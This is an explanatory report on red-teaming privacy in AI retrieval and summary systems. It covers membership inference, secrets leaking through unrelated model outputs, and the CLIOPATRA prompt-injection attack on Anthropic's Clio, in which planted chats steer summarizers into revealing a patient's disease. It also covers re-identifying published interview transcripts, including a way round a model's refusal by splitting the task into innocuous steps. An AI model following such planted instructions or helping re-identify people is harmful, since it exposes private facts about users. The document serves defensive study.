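The documents outside the store have to resemble those inside it. If the store held interviews with nurses and the outside documents were news articles, an attack could score well just by recognizing talk about hospitals. *DCMI* (2025) uses outside documents from the same distribution as the store, with no overlap in content. *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference* (2026) also matches the proportion of each topic and uses equal numbers of inside and outside documents, so guessing scores 50 percent. Its attacker scored 70.22 percent against a store without differential privacy.

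The cleanest method is to split one collection at random before loading any of it. *E-MIA* (2026) compares 1,000 random documents from the store with 1,000 that the researchers kept out. Correct answers about the second group must come from the model's memory or from chance resemblances. For the hospital study, a red team could load a random half of the 2,000 transcripts, run the attack, and then swap the halves. Each interview would serve once as a member and once as a non-member, which would cancel out differences in how easy the interviews are to guess. The interviews with the nurse and the colleague who caught her error would have to go in the same half. Otherwise, the colleague's account could support answers about the nurse's interview when the nurse's interview was not in the store.

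Chen and colleagues object that attackers rarely have an exact copy of a private document. For interviews, the people most likely to have one are the participant, the interviewer and anyone they shared it with. But an attacker may not need an exact copy. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, gave the attacker only a paraphrase, and their attacks beat three earlier ones in many cases. They tested a related design, in which the system retrieves worked examples to guide the model, so the result is only tentative evidence about retrieval pipelines. If it applies to them too, someone who heard the nurse tell her story in detail might be able to check whether it is in the archive.

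### Secrets in unrelated answers

The attacks described so far use answers about the records, but two studies from 2026 recovered secrets from answers about something else. Each word a language model chooses depends on everything in its input, so a secret in the input can slightly change the answer even when the answer never mentions it.

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number, told them to protect it, and asked for harmless things such as lists of numbers. All eight refused to reveal the secret when asked directly. But many avoided the secret number when writing other numbers, which revealed it. An attacker can train a small decoder to read this pattern by giving the same model secrets the attacker has chosen and collecting its responses.

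In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the input of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and asked it for lists of ten random even numbers. They threw out any list containing the PIN or something close to it. The attacker then inserted candidate PINs into a copy of the input, calculated how likely the model was to write the remaining lists with each candidate, and guessed the PIN that made them most likely.

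| | Fairoze and colleagues | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The target's text answers, plus ordinary use of the same model to train a decoder | The target's text answers, the model's weights, and at least a close approximation of the prompt |
| Outputs | Ten per secret for each request in the data; results are for the best request and number of queries | About 20 lists per PIN |
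| Four-digit secrets recovered exactly | 82% with Claude Opus 4.6, the highest of the eight | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Chance | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The 82 percent figure depended on the attacker choosing each request based on the digits already recovered. With fixed requests, it was 44 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked every two-digit secret, which a random guess would get right 1 percent of the time. For eight-digit secrets, the best attack got 41 percent of individual digits right, compared with 10 percent by chance. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast showed no leakage for secrets of four or more digits.

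Stronger secrecy instructions had opposite effects in the two studies, so an operator can't assume that firmer wording will help. On Claude Opus 4.6, a long and emphatic instruction raised the share of digits that Fairoze and colleagues recovered from about 5 to 64 percent, probably because it made the model avoid the number more consistently. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave a model one of four PINs or no PIN, and tested how often one list revealed which of these five conditions it was in. Warning Qwen3-8B that someone would audit its output for leaks cut the rate from 79 to 44 percent, still well above the 20 percent expected by chance.

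#### From PINs to interviews

Neither study shows that an attacker could recover a long record this way. An attacker can compare all 10,000 possible values of a four-digit PIN, but could not list every possible 6,000-word interview. Both teams leave free text for later work. Bhardwaj and colleagues' result was also weaker on other models. They recovered one of six PINs exactly on Phi-3.5-Mini and none on OLMo-2-7B.

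In these experiments, the secret was in the model's input for every request, as it might be for a personal assistant with a file of facts about its user. A retrieval pipeline adds the nurse's passage to the input only when it resembles the question, so a request for random numbers would probably not retrieve it. Fairoze and colleagues also found that their number attack depends on the instructions singling out the value to protect. The attack did no better than chance on other numbers in the same input. A general instruction to keep interviews confidential does not single out any particular value.

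Their test on personal memories is closer to a research-summary system. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 facts about one user, such as a health condition, and had it carry out routine writing tasks. A trained classifier then predicted whether each fact had been in the input. It marked as present 64 percent of the facts that were there and 32 percent of those that weren't, an advantage of 0.32 over guessing. A language model that looked for the facts in the text had an advantage of only 0.06. Some of the classifier's gain came from marking facts as present more readily. When the researchers set it to the language model's false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent, it found 14 percent of the facts, compared with 8 percent for the language model.

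This kind of yes-or-no question could also apply to interviews. A red team could prepare two versions of the nurse's transcript, one with the overdose and one without, and ask questions about her shift that retrieve the same passage. If a classifier could identify which version the system had used, even from answers that never mention the error, the system would be leaking the error through the rest of what it writes about her.

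## Inferring one person's private facts from aggregate summaries

Someone who already knows a little about a nurse may learn more about her from the descriptions and counts that an aggregate-summary system publishes. Researchers call learning a private fact about an identifiable person attribute disclosure, whether or not the system reveals any source text. Anthropic's threat model counts it as a harm even if the fact appears nowhere in the published data, and gives the example of inferring that someone has a serious medical condition.

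### A game with a known answer

A red team can measure attribute disclosure only if it knows the right answers. Researchers therefore run the test as a game between an attacker and a defender, an approach that *Let the Privacy Games Begin!* traces to cryptography. For the hospital study, one round could go like this:

1. The defender writes a target record with a public part and a private part. The public part might be that a night-shift nurse at a small rural hospital once gave a wrong dose, and the private part might be the name of the drug.
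2. The defender adds the record to the others and runs the system.
3. The attacker, who knows only the public part, reads the published output and names a drug.
4. The defender compares the answer with the truth.

After many rounds with different targets, the share of correct answers is the attack success rate.

That rate depends on who the targets are. *Synthetic Data* (2020) studies artificial data that organizations release in place of real records. Its attacker picks the target, and its results cover five outliers, people whose records are unlike the rest. In *DeSIA*, the attacker knows everything about the target except the sensitive attribute, and also knows that nobody else in the data has the same combination of traits. Knowing this helps a great deal, because if two night-shift nurses from small rural hospitals had given interviews, an attacker who found the story of the overdose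 wouldn't know which of them had told it.

An attacker may also guess a private fact correctly without using any information from the system. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compares attacks on machine-learning models with imputation, which predicts a person's missing value from their other values without using the model. Imputation beat three of the attacks and roughly tied with a fourth. Most of those attacks' apparent success at extracting private facts came from ordinary correlations. The game therefore needs either a guessing baseline or secrets that the defender assigns at random.

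### What counts can reveal

Counts can disclose a private fact even when no text describes it. Anthropic gives the example of a system that reports 70 percent "low" frustration and 29 percent "medium" for a cluster of 100 conversations. The system withholds the "high" category because it is too small, but readers can infer that the one remaining conversation belongs there. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organization.

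In *DeSIA*, researchers at Imperial College London automated this kind of deduction. They took US census records in groups of about 450 people and released one count for every four people, such as the number of women of a certain age. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and race and had to infer whether the person was Hispanic, an attribute the researchers had assigned at random.

The software first looks for a complete set of records that fits every count, then for another that also fits but gives the target the opposite value. If no second set exists, the attacker knows the target's value for certain. Otherwise, the software simulates 20,000 data sets, computes the same counts for each, and trains a classifier to estimate which value is more likely.

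Across all targets, the attack had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier attack and 0.5 for guessing. With false alarms limited to one per 1,000 people, it still identified 14 percent of the people it was meant to find. The researchers report this stricter figure because an average can hide a few people whom the counts expose almost completely.

An attacker who can add records may be able to work out one person's data by subtraction. Suppose an operator publishes counts for groups of at least 100 users, and one group consists of the target and 99 accounts the attacker controls. The attacker subtracts those accounts' data from the counts, which leaves the target's. Annamalai and colleagues outline an attack along these lines on the system that OpenAI uses to study ChatGPT conversations, which sorts chats under fixed labels and publishes only results aggregated over 100 users.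 They have not carried out this attack, but they did carry out one on written descriptions.

### How CLIOPATRA works

Annamalai and colleagues ran an attack called CLIOPATRA on their local copy of Clio. In each round, they added one chat about an invented patient to 1,000 chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one randomly chosen symptom, and had to pick the patient's disease from a list. They repeated this for 100 patients with each of the four model families they used to run the copy, which were Claude and the open-weight Qwen, Gemma and Llama.

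The attack uses prompt injection at two stages. The planted chats contain an instruction that makes the model writing a short answer about each chat describe a patient with the target's age, gender and known symptom. The short answer about the target's chat often mentions the same details, so the embedding model gives it a similar vector, and the clustering step may group it with the planted ones. If it does, 49 planted chats and the target's chat form a cluster of 50, which meets any minimum size up to 50.

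The planted short answers also contain an instruction that makes the larger model include any medical history it finds when it describes the cluster. The attacker doesn't know the target's disease, so none of the planted chats mention one. If the description names a disease, it almost certainly comes from the target's chat. The attacker then searches the published clusters for the details they already know about the target and finds the disease in the same description.

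In *Research highlight*, a blog post from soon after the CLIOPATRA paper first appeared in March 2026, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines calls CLIOPATRA a clever new version of an old attack. A minimum cluster size is a form of k-anonymity, a rule that hides each person in a group of at least k. Researchers have known for decades that the rule fails if an attacker can supply the other members. CLIOPATRA adds prompt injection, which gets the summarizer to report a detail from a single record instead of describing what the records have in common.

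The attack works only if the target's disease gets into the short answer and the target's chat lands in the planted cluster:

| Models running the copy | Short answers that included the disease | Targets that joined the planted cluster | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73% | 89% | 65% |
| Gemma | 39% | 46% | 18% |
| Llama | 51% | 52% | 27% |
| Claude | 49% | 43% | 21% |

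The last column is the product of the two before it. It is close to the share of targets whose disease the attacker learned with near certainty, which was 65 percent with Qwen and 17 percent with Claude.

The 17 percent figure is more relevant to Clio than the 65 percent, because Anthropic built Clio to run on Claude and wrote its prompts for Claude. A reader could easily mistake the "up to 65% of cases" in the paper's abstract for Clio's leak rate. Even the 17 percent does not measure the system Anthropic runs today. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, wrote the short answers in the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the clusters because the model in Clio's original design was no longer available. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models.

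The attacker can't control what the first model writes about the target, so an operator can do the most to stop the attack at that stage, by keeping the disease out of the short answer. Multiple-choice questions would help, because the model can't add a disease that isn't among the choices.

### Guessing and abstaining

With Claude models, Annamalai and colleagues report two success rates for the same attack, 34 percent and 17 percent. The attacker gets 34 percent right when it has to name a disease for every target, guessing from the patient's age, gender and symptom if the clusters reveal nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the right disease 22 percent of the time from those three facts alone, which is the baseline for guessing.

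When allowed to abstain, the attacker answered only if a cluster description matched the known details and named a disease. It answered for 17 of the 100 targets and got all 17 right. When forced to answer for every target, it got 17 more right by guessing on the other 83, a hit rate of about 20 percent, which is close to the baseline.

Two measures describe an attacker who can abstain:

- precision = correct answers / answers given = 17 / 17 = 100 percent
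- abstention rate = targets without an answer / all targets = 83 / 100 = 83 percent

A red team should report both precision and recall, because an attacker can reach perfect precision by answering once and being right. High precision makes the answers usable. An employer who wanted to know which of 100 applicants had a particular illness could do little with 34 correct diagnoses mixed with 66 wrong ones, but could act on 17 reliable ones.

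Seventeen answers are too few to prove that the attack never errs. An attack with a true precision of 84 percent would still get all 17 right about one time in 20. But the design gives good reason to expect few errors, since the planted chats contain no diseases.

Forced guessing can also make an attack look as if it has improved when the system leaks little more. Annamalai and colleagues repeated the test with new patients and told the attacker five symptoms instead of one:

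| | One symptom, always guesses | Five symptoms, always guesses | Five symptoms, may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing baseline | 22% | 50% | |
| Qwen | 71% | 93% | 77% |
| Gemma | 37% | 71% | 37% |
| Llama | 37% | 60% | 23% |
| Claude | 34% | 63% | 26% |

With Claude, forced success rose from 34 to 63 percent. Most of the increase came from better guessing, because an attacker can often infer the disease from five symptoms without Clio. The share of targets whose disease the attacker actually extracted rose only from 17 to 26 percent.

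A better guessing model has the same effect. When the researchers gave the model an example of each disease, the baseline rose from 22 to 36 percent, and forced success against Claude rose from 34 to 44 percent. The clusters had not leaked anything more, and the advantage over guessing, calculated the same way as for the invented nurses, fell slightly from 0.15 to 0.13.

### Larger samples

A sample of 1,000 chats is far smaller than the roughly 250,000 in each of Anthropic's pilot runs. Annamalai and colleagues tested larger samples with five known symptoms and Claude models. Forced success was 63 percent with 1,000 chats, 54 percent with 10,000 and 52 percent with 100,000. Guessing alone gets 50 percent, so nearly all the successes with 100,000 chats were guesses, and the attack extracted the disease of only two of the 100 targets.

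The number of clusters probably explains much of the fall. The researchers kept the average cluster at 50 chats, so the copy sorted 1,000 chats into about 20 clusters and 100,000 chats into about 2,000. Because 20 clusters have to cover everything people discuss with a chatbot, only a few could fit a medical question. When there are 2,000 clusters, the target's short answer has to resemble the planted ones much more closely to be grouped with them.

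Two successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 percent. The rate at 250,000 chats may well be lower. But an attacker could improve the odds by learning more about the target or by having a language model read the clusters. In the test with one known symptom, using a language model instead of a simple text search raised forced success by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Annamalai and colleagues defend the small samples by arguing that privacy tests usually involve thousands of records, and that a leak at that scale calls the protections as a whole into question. They point out that Tamkin and colleagues used 5,000 conversations in their own privacy evaluation. That is a fair reply to anyone who cites that evaluation's clean result as evidence that Clio is safe. But the 17 percent figure is not an estimate for a full-sized run, because Annamalai and colleagues also found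 that the attack gets weaker as the sample grows.

They also argue that privacy depends on the worst case, so extracting the diseases of even a handful of people is a serious breach. This is a sound reason not to treat 2 percent as zero, since protecting the other 98 percent of users does not help the users in that 2 percent.

Desfontaines notes that the experiments took place in lab conditions, and that random sampling and limited access to the results may protect users well enough in practice. But he objects that Tamkin and colleagues did not base their privacy analysis on either safeguard, and presented the design as safe in itself. Limited access protects users less now than when he wrote, because in August 2026 Anthropic published the clusters from its pilot.

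### A secret nobody could guess

In another experiment, Annamalai and colleagues replaced the patients with 100 users who wanted help building an app for a named company. Each chat contained an API key, a kind of password that lets software use an online service. The attacker knew the company and the type of app but could not realistically guess the key. Each key was made of 24 random letters and digits, so the chance of guessing it was about one in 2 × 10³⁷.

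With Claude models and 1,000 WildChat chats, the attacker recovered 56 of the 100 keys. In the other 44 cases, the first model's short answer did not contain the key, so the attacker recovered every key that appeared in a short answer.

The 56 percent figure probably overstates how often Clio would pass on a key from a typical chat. The researchers wrote all 100 chats from one template, in which the user asks for the company name and the key to appear in the app exactly as given. That request may have encouraged the first model to copy them into its short answer. Still, the model often failed to follow its instructions to leave out all proper nouns and personal details.

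### Why the privacy check flagged nothing

Clio's automated privacy auditor, which Annamalai and colleagues tested separately from the main runs, passed all 163 clusters that had revealed a disease to an attacker who knew five symptoms. The result was the same whether the auditor was a model from the same family as the rest of the Clio copy or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The auditor gave 58 percent of the clusters the top grade of 5, meaning no identifying details. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender are common information, and that the illnesses were generic.

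Those explanations are reasonable under the rules Anthropic gave the auditor. The grades measure how far a text narrows down who someone is, not how sensitive it is. In one example from the auditor's instructions, a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5. A stranger could not identify someone from a description of a 42-year-old man with headaches and a history of asthma, but CLIOPATRA's attacker already knows who the man is and only needs to learn about the asthma.

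The auditor scored 98 percent on texts with visible private details. In a CLIOPATRA cluster, 49 of the 50 records are fake, and the disease in the description comes from the one real record. The description would look the same if 50 real patients had asked about the same illness, so even a more capable model would have difficulty telling the two cases apart if it read only the description.

A better check would use software to count how many of the short answers behind the description mention each detail, and remove any detail that too few support. This applies the rule for paraphrases, that a summary should still hold if any single record is deleted. In the attack, all 50 short answers might mention the patient's age, but only one would mention the disease.

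A fixed minimum would not stop every attacker. If a detail had to appear in ten records before the description could include it, an attacker who suspected that the target had asthma could plant nine records that mentioned it. If asthma then appeared in the description, at least one mention must have come from someone else, perhaps the target. Systems with differential privacy add random noise to such counts to make this test unreliable.

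Checking the descriptions for ages and genders would not be enough either. In the disguised version of the attack, the description appears to be about something else and contains a number known to the attacker instead of the patient's details. With Claude models, the disguise reduced the share of planted clusters whose descriptions mentioned age or gender from 100 to 18 percent, while forced success stayed about the same, at 64 percent compared with 63.

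### Invented patients and known models

The 17 percent applies to people who state everything the attacker needs, because the researchers told the model that wrote the chats to give the patient's age, gender, race, symptoms and medical history in every chat. Real users often leave some of these out, and a disease the user never mentions can't leak. Annamalai and colleagues expect the results to carry over to real chats, but they leave that test, with an ethics review, to future work. A red team could partly test this by removing one or two details from each invented chat and measuring how much the success rate falls.

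The attacker also knew which models the copy used, and the researchers wrote different planted text for each model family. They consider this reasonable, and it largely fits Anthropic's own threat model, in which no part of the method is secret. They also note that the disguised version partly rewords the planted text and still has 100 percent precision. This is evidence that the exact wording matters little, but not that text written for one model would work on another. The red team could easily test this by writing the planted text for one version of Claude and running the copy on the next.

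### Is an illness without a name a leak?

The descriptions in the experiment contained an age, a gender, symptoms and a disease, but no name, so a defender of Clio could say that it did what its designers promised. Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization, and the instructions to the first model list things like names, locations and phone numbers.

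Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's designers made the much broader claim that it preserves privacy. They add that Clio's instructions end the list of personal details with "and so on". They also cite the API-key experiment because it involved company names, which the instructions explicitly rule out.

Anthropic's 2026 threat model provides a better argument than the original paper. Its definition of attribute disclosure counts a correct, confident answer about a known person's disease as a privacy harm, even if the published text identifies nobody.

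But the attacker also has to be sure that the cluster is about the right person. In the experiment, the target's chat was always in the sample, among only 1,000 others, so a matching patient was almost certain to be the target. A match would be much less certain in a large study. Suppose 1 percent of 250,000 conversations gave a patient's age, gender and symptoms. Those 2,500 patients might fall into 140 combinations of age and gender, about 18 in each. If one in ten had the known symptom, about two conversations would match.

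The planted chats could then attract a stranger's conversation, especially if the random sample had missed the target's. The attacker would see a description with the right age, gender and symptom and confidently assign the stranger's disease to the target. The 100 percent precision therefore applies only when the target's chat is in the sample and few others resemble it. A red team can test how much this matters by adding invented patients who share the target's public details but have other diseases, and by leaving the target out of some rounds, where any confident answer would be a false alarm.

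However, having several matches does not always protect the target. Anthropic accepts that an attack can succeed by narrowing a finding to a small set of real people, depending on how sensitive the finding is. It considers twenty candidates a much smaller concern for a cluster about swimming than for one about ending a relationship. If both matching patients had the same disease, the attacker would learn the target's diagnosis without knowing which conversation was theirs.

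## Identifying the person behind a record

In re-identification, the attacker starts with a record or summary that contains no names and tries to identify the person it describes, whereas the attacker in CLIOPATRA already knows who the patient is and looks for a fact about them.

A red team can recover a record without learning whose it is. A tester who copies all thirty chunks of the nurse's interview out of the hospital system may still have no idea who she is. Another tester, playing her former colleague, might recognize her from one published sentence about an unreported overdose at a small rural hospital, without recovering any of the transcript. A red team therefore needs to measure both how much source text testers copy and whether they can identify the person.

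### Three tests for anonymous data

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, proposed a standard for deciding when data no longer identify anyone. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, data that pass three tests count as anonymous, and EU data-protection law does not apply to them.

Data pass the No Record Isolation test if they contain no combination of attributes that is unique to one person. A record means everything in the data that relates to the same person, so longer records are more likely to fail. The hospital interviews are 6,000 words each and practically every one is unique, so the archive would fail the test even with all the names removed. A description of eighty speakers passes unless it still includes a detail from just one of them.

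Data pass the No Linkage test if nobody can link them to another dataset about the same person, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*. Another law firm, Sidley, notes in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that probable links count as well as certain ones. The EDPB expects answers to an opinion survey without demographic details to pass, because nobody is likely to have recorded the same answers elsewhere. A scientist's account of a published experiment would fail because the paper is online. The nurse never filed a report, so a stranger has little to link her story to.

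Data pass the No Inference test if nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from them. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the data, and does not follow from general knowledge. The EDPB gives the example of someone inferring from "Green is a popular colour" that a man named Connor likes green. This conclusion is specific but not meaningful, because it does not depend on anything Connor told anyone. An operator can settle a less obvious case using the deletion check for paraphrases, which means removing the person's record and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

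A method that reliably identifies even one person is enough to fail the test, but a correct guess alone is not. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone tries to infer the salaries of a large organization's employees and gets one right, but can't tell which one, so the inference doesn't count. By this standard, the diagnoses that CLIOPATRA's attacker read in a cluster description would count, but the ones it had to guess probably would not.

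After a failed test, the operator still has to work out whether someone could use the failure to single a person out and treat them differently. The answer can vary from one reader to another. The EDPB describes a research institute that keeps a table of patient data under tight security. The institute can leave the patients' friends and relatives out of its assessment, because they are extremely unlikely to see the table even if it leaks. An operator that publishes its summaries can't make this argument, because anyone can read them, including the nurse's colleagues.

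The tests may still change. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version since; its announcement after the November plenary was about contracts for transferring personal data. The draft updates a 2014 opinion that contained earlier versions of the tests.

### The harms Anthropic counts

Anthropic assesses each release of cluster descriptions against the draft's three tests. It also lists four outcomes that it treats as harms:

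| Harm | Anthropic's example | A possible case in the hospital study |
|---|---|---|
| Identity linkage | A named person used Claude to discuss their bankruptcy | A named nurse gave an interview |
| Attribute disclosure | A particular person has a serious medical condition | The nurse's error involved a blood thinner |
| Small-group disclosure | Something sensitive about the members of one local congregation | The night staff of one ward leave errors unreported |
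| Organizational disclosure | A recognizable company's unannounced product plans | A recognizable hospital plans to close a ward |

The EDPB's tests protect only people, so they cover small-group disclosure but not organizational disclosure. The EDPB describes a manager who learns that the whole team answered a survey and that nobody rated the company's culture above 3 out of 5. Without seeing any of the replies, the manager knows that every member of the team is critical of the culture.

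Anthropic does not count findings about large anonymous groups as privacy harms, such as the fact that some Claude users are looking for jobs. Nor does it count unflattering findings, for example that many users want advice on cheating on their partners. If someone plants conversations to make a topic look more common than it is, Anthropic counts that as a threat to the research rather than to privacy. Working out a count that the system has withheld, or recognizing a software tool that many unrelated people use, could make a harm more likely, but Anthropic does not count either as a harm in itself.

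#### Twenty candidates

Anthropic worries much less about an attacker narrowing a cluster to twenty people if the topic is swimming than if it is ending a relationship. If one of the twenty people wrote the conversation, each has a 5 percent chance of being the author, but if the cluster consists of those twenty people, the attacker knows the fact about all of them. A red team should therefore report the number of candidates and how likely the finding is to be true of each.

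Sensitivity matters in both cases. A jealous partner might act on a 5 percent chance, while few people would care that someone swims, even if they were certain of it. But the topic alone doesn't show who could be hurt. Revealing that someone swims could hurt them if they are on sick leave with a back injury. Anthropic is right not to set a safe number of candidates, but the people judging sensitivity see only the cluster's description and may not know who is in it.

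#### A count found by subtraction

In Anthropic's example of a withheld count, a reader learns that exactly one of 100 conversations showed high frustration. This arguably fails the No Record Isolation test, because only one conversation has that combination of topic and frustration level. But the reader cannot tell whose conversation it was.

The EDPB gives an example in which subtraction does identify someone. A company publishes the total salary of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that it employs six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 between them. The sixth therefore earns

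€550,000 − €480,000 = €70,000

Anyone who knows which engineer is not on that team can tell whose salary it is. The arithmetic is no harder than in Anthropic's example, but here the remaining person's place in the company is known.

Anthropic's exclusion is therefore reasonable for conversations drawn at random from a very large number of users. It would be riskier in the hospital study. Suppose the researchers report that 40 night nurses in one district described an error, that 39 had reported it, and that they are withholding the last category because it is too small. Readers can subtract to find that the category contains one nurse, and a manager who can see which of the 40 never filed a report can probably identify that nurse. The researchers could prevent this by merging the small category with another one.

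Repeated releases make subtraction easier because someone can compare two sets of totals from the same people. Anthropic avoids this by drawing a new random sample from a different time window for each study, and would reconsider if several studies shared a sample. The hospital team has only its 2,000 interviews, so it would have to check every new table against all the earlier ones.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

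The best evidence of what a transcript can reveal without names comes from interviews that Anthropic chose to publish. In December 2025, it released 1,250 conversations between an AI interviewer and professionals who use AI at work: 1,000 with people from the general workforce, 125 with scientists and 125 with people in creative jobs. Anthropic had redacted some details.

Li studied the 125 scientists in January 2026. The interviewer had asked each of them to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output, a question that invites identifying details. A language model found 24 interviews that mentioned published work. For each one, an AI agent searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in every candidate. Li repeated the search until no new matches received the highest rating. Seven interviews had a match with that rating, and Li accepted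 six after checking them by hand.

The six matches are a quarter of the interviews that Li searched for, but only 4.8 percent of all the scientists. A match doesn't always identify the interviewee. Some matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which has one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Details in the interview may narrow them down.

In October 2026, Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. They gave a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, each full transcript and told it to identify the speaker using web search. The first pass produced 124 interviews with a high-confidence candidate, or 9.9 percent, but most of these did not survive the later checks:

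| Stage | Interviews |
|---|---|
| High-confidence candidate on the first pass | 124 |
| – a named person | 61 |
| – the published dataset itself | 60 |
| – a business | 3 |
| Dataset cases that led to a named person when run again | 11 |
| Interviews with a named person to check (61 + 11) | 72 |
| Passed repeated runs | 42 |
| Added from a separate search | 1 |
| Verified matches | 43 |

In nearly half of the first-pass results, the agent had found Anthropic's dataset online rather than identified anyone. A red team that tests with public transcripts should block the dataset from the search results, or its agents may report the same false success.

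In the separate search, Wen and Li never told the model to identify anyone. They split the task into steps that look harmless on their own, such as listing the details of someone's work and finding public works that match. This search found 27 of the 43 matches, including the one that the direct instruction had missed. A model that refuses to identify people may therefore still do most of the work needed to identify them.

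#### Checking a match without an answer key

Neither study could look up the right answers, because no list of the interviewees' real names is public. Li compared each transcript with the matching publication to see whether the methods, results, timing and team make-up agreed. In the rejected seventh case, the project still seemed to be under review, so there was no publication to compare. The search had found earlier papers by overlapping groups of authors, which suggests that the interviewee could become identifiable once the work is published.

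Wen and Li relied mainly on repetition. They ran the search up to four times for each interview and accepted a match only if the same person appeared in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. They rejected cases in which different runs confidently named different people.

Repetition removes names that come up by chance, but it can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If the best-known person in a small field fits the description better than the real interviewee, the model could give the same wrong name in all four runs. Li's comparison is better evidence because it uses details from the publication, although it depends on one researcher's judgment. Only the interviewees could confirm the matches, and contacting the suspected people could expose them. Some of the 43 matches may therefore be wrong, and the strict rule and small model may also have missed some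 real ones.

Wen and Li got around this problem by creating 822 mock interviews, so they knew whom each one described. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model failed to identify them, it named a specific wrong person in 81.6 percent of cases. In a real attack, that person would be blamed for what the interviewee had said.

#### Did Anthropic promise anonymity?

Li reported the matches to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the transcripts down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication of the raw transcripts and that it had advised them to omit identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. By Anthropic's account,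 no promise is broken when someone matches a transcript to a person, but a participant who remembered only the interviewer's reassurance could reasonably disagree.

### What a transcript is worth without names

These studies show that removing names does not make an extracted transcript harmless. If an attacker extracted all 2,000 hospital interviews and matched them at the same rate as the Interviewer transcripts, 3.4 percent, they could identify about 69 people from public information.

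The real number would depend on how much information about the participants is online. In the mock interviews, Wen and Li's models confidently and correctly named 51 percent of professors on average, but only 6 percent of actors. A professor's employer, field and publications are easy to search and together point to one person, whereas many actors share the same credits. Most nurses publish nothing about their work, so a web search would probably identify fewer of them than professors. The nurse's colleagues could recognize the nurse without a web search, but none of these experiments included people who already knew the participants.

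The studies do not show how often an outsider could identify someone through a research-summary system, because every attack began with the full text, which an outsider would first have to extract. A perfect copying attack of 200 queries, with five chunks per query, would recover 1,000 of the hospital archive's 60,000 chunks. If these were spread evenly, there would be one chunk for every two interviews. An attacker interested in one interview could recover more of it by asking about neighbouring passages or searching for the same participant code.

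Wen and Li found that successful searches on the real interviews often drew on the first exchange, in which people described their job, employer and expertise. A single chunk from the beginning could therefore identify someone more easily than ten from the middle. A red team could measure this by giving an agent one chunk at a time, then larger portions, and recording when it first names the right person. An operator could leave the opening answer out of the store or replace it with a general job description.

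The red team has to make sure that its agent is fully attempting to identify people. When Wen and Li added an instruction to protect privacy, average accuracy on 143 mock interviews fell from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly, even though the right name had appeared in its search results for 62 percent of the interviews. The results should include the search logs, because a tester who read only the final answers would conclude that the transcripts were safe when the model had withheld the names.

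### Rewriting transcripts to resist AI agents

Even a complete extraction reveals less if nobody can trace the transcripts in the store. The usual first step is to mask names, places and dates with software such as Microsoft's Presidio. In Wen and Li's tests on the same 143 mock interviews, this masking reduced the models' average accuracy only from 75.1 to 62.0 percent, and the most successful model still identified 85.3 percent of the people. People could be identified from ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a period of time.

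*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, May 2026) presents a more thorough method, called AURA. First, a model with web search looks for details that could identify the speaker, starting with eight standard attributes, including age, location and occupation, and adding any others that matter in that transcript. Another model then rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those attributes. Software compares the result with the original to find the passages that had to change, and masks only those. Finally, a model writes several replacements for the masked passages, and AURA picks the version that reveals the least about the speaker. If versions tie, it picks the one that loses the least information.

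The researchers tested AURA on 53 Interviewer transcripts for which they had evidence pointing to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. That is a looser rule than the one behind the 43 verified matches. They measured usefulness by pairing facts about each speaker's background with facts about what the speaker said. In the hospital study, one pair might be that the speaker works nights and that she feared blame. A model then checked how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover. The strongest of three attacking models, GPT-5.4-mini, produced these results:

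| Method | Transcripts re-identified, of 53 | Fact pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 40 | 95.6% |
| One AI rewrite, detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One AI rewrite, brief instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier repeated-rewriting method | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes only | 14 | 72.7% |
| AURA, with attributes added for each transcript | 6 | 72.0% |
| Differential privacy, strict (ε = 10 per token) | 0 | 0.0% |
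| Differential privacy, loose (ε = 140 per token) | 10 | 59.3% |

The methods that kept nearly everything in the transcripts left most speakers identifiable, while the one that protected everyone made the text useless. AURA fell in between. Adding attributes to hide for each transcript cut re-identifications from 14 to 6 with almost no further loss of usefulness, so it is worth running an attack on each transcript before deciding what to hide.

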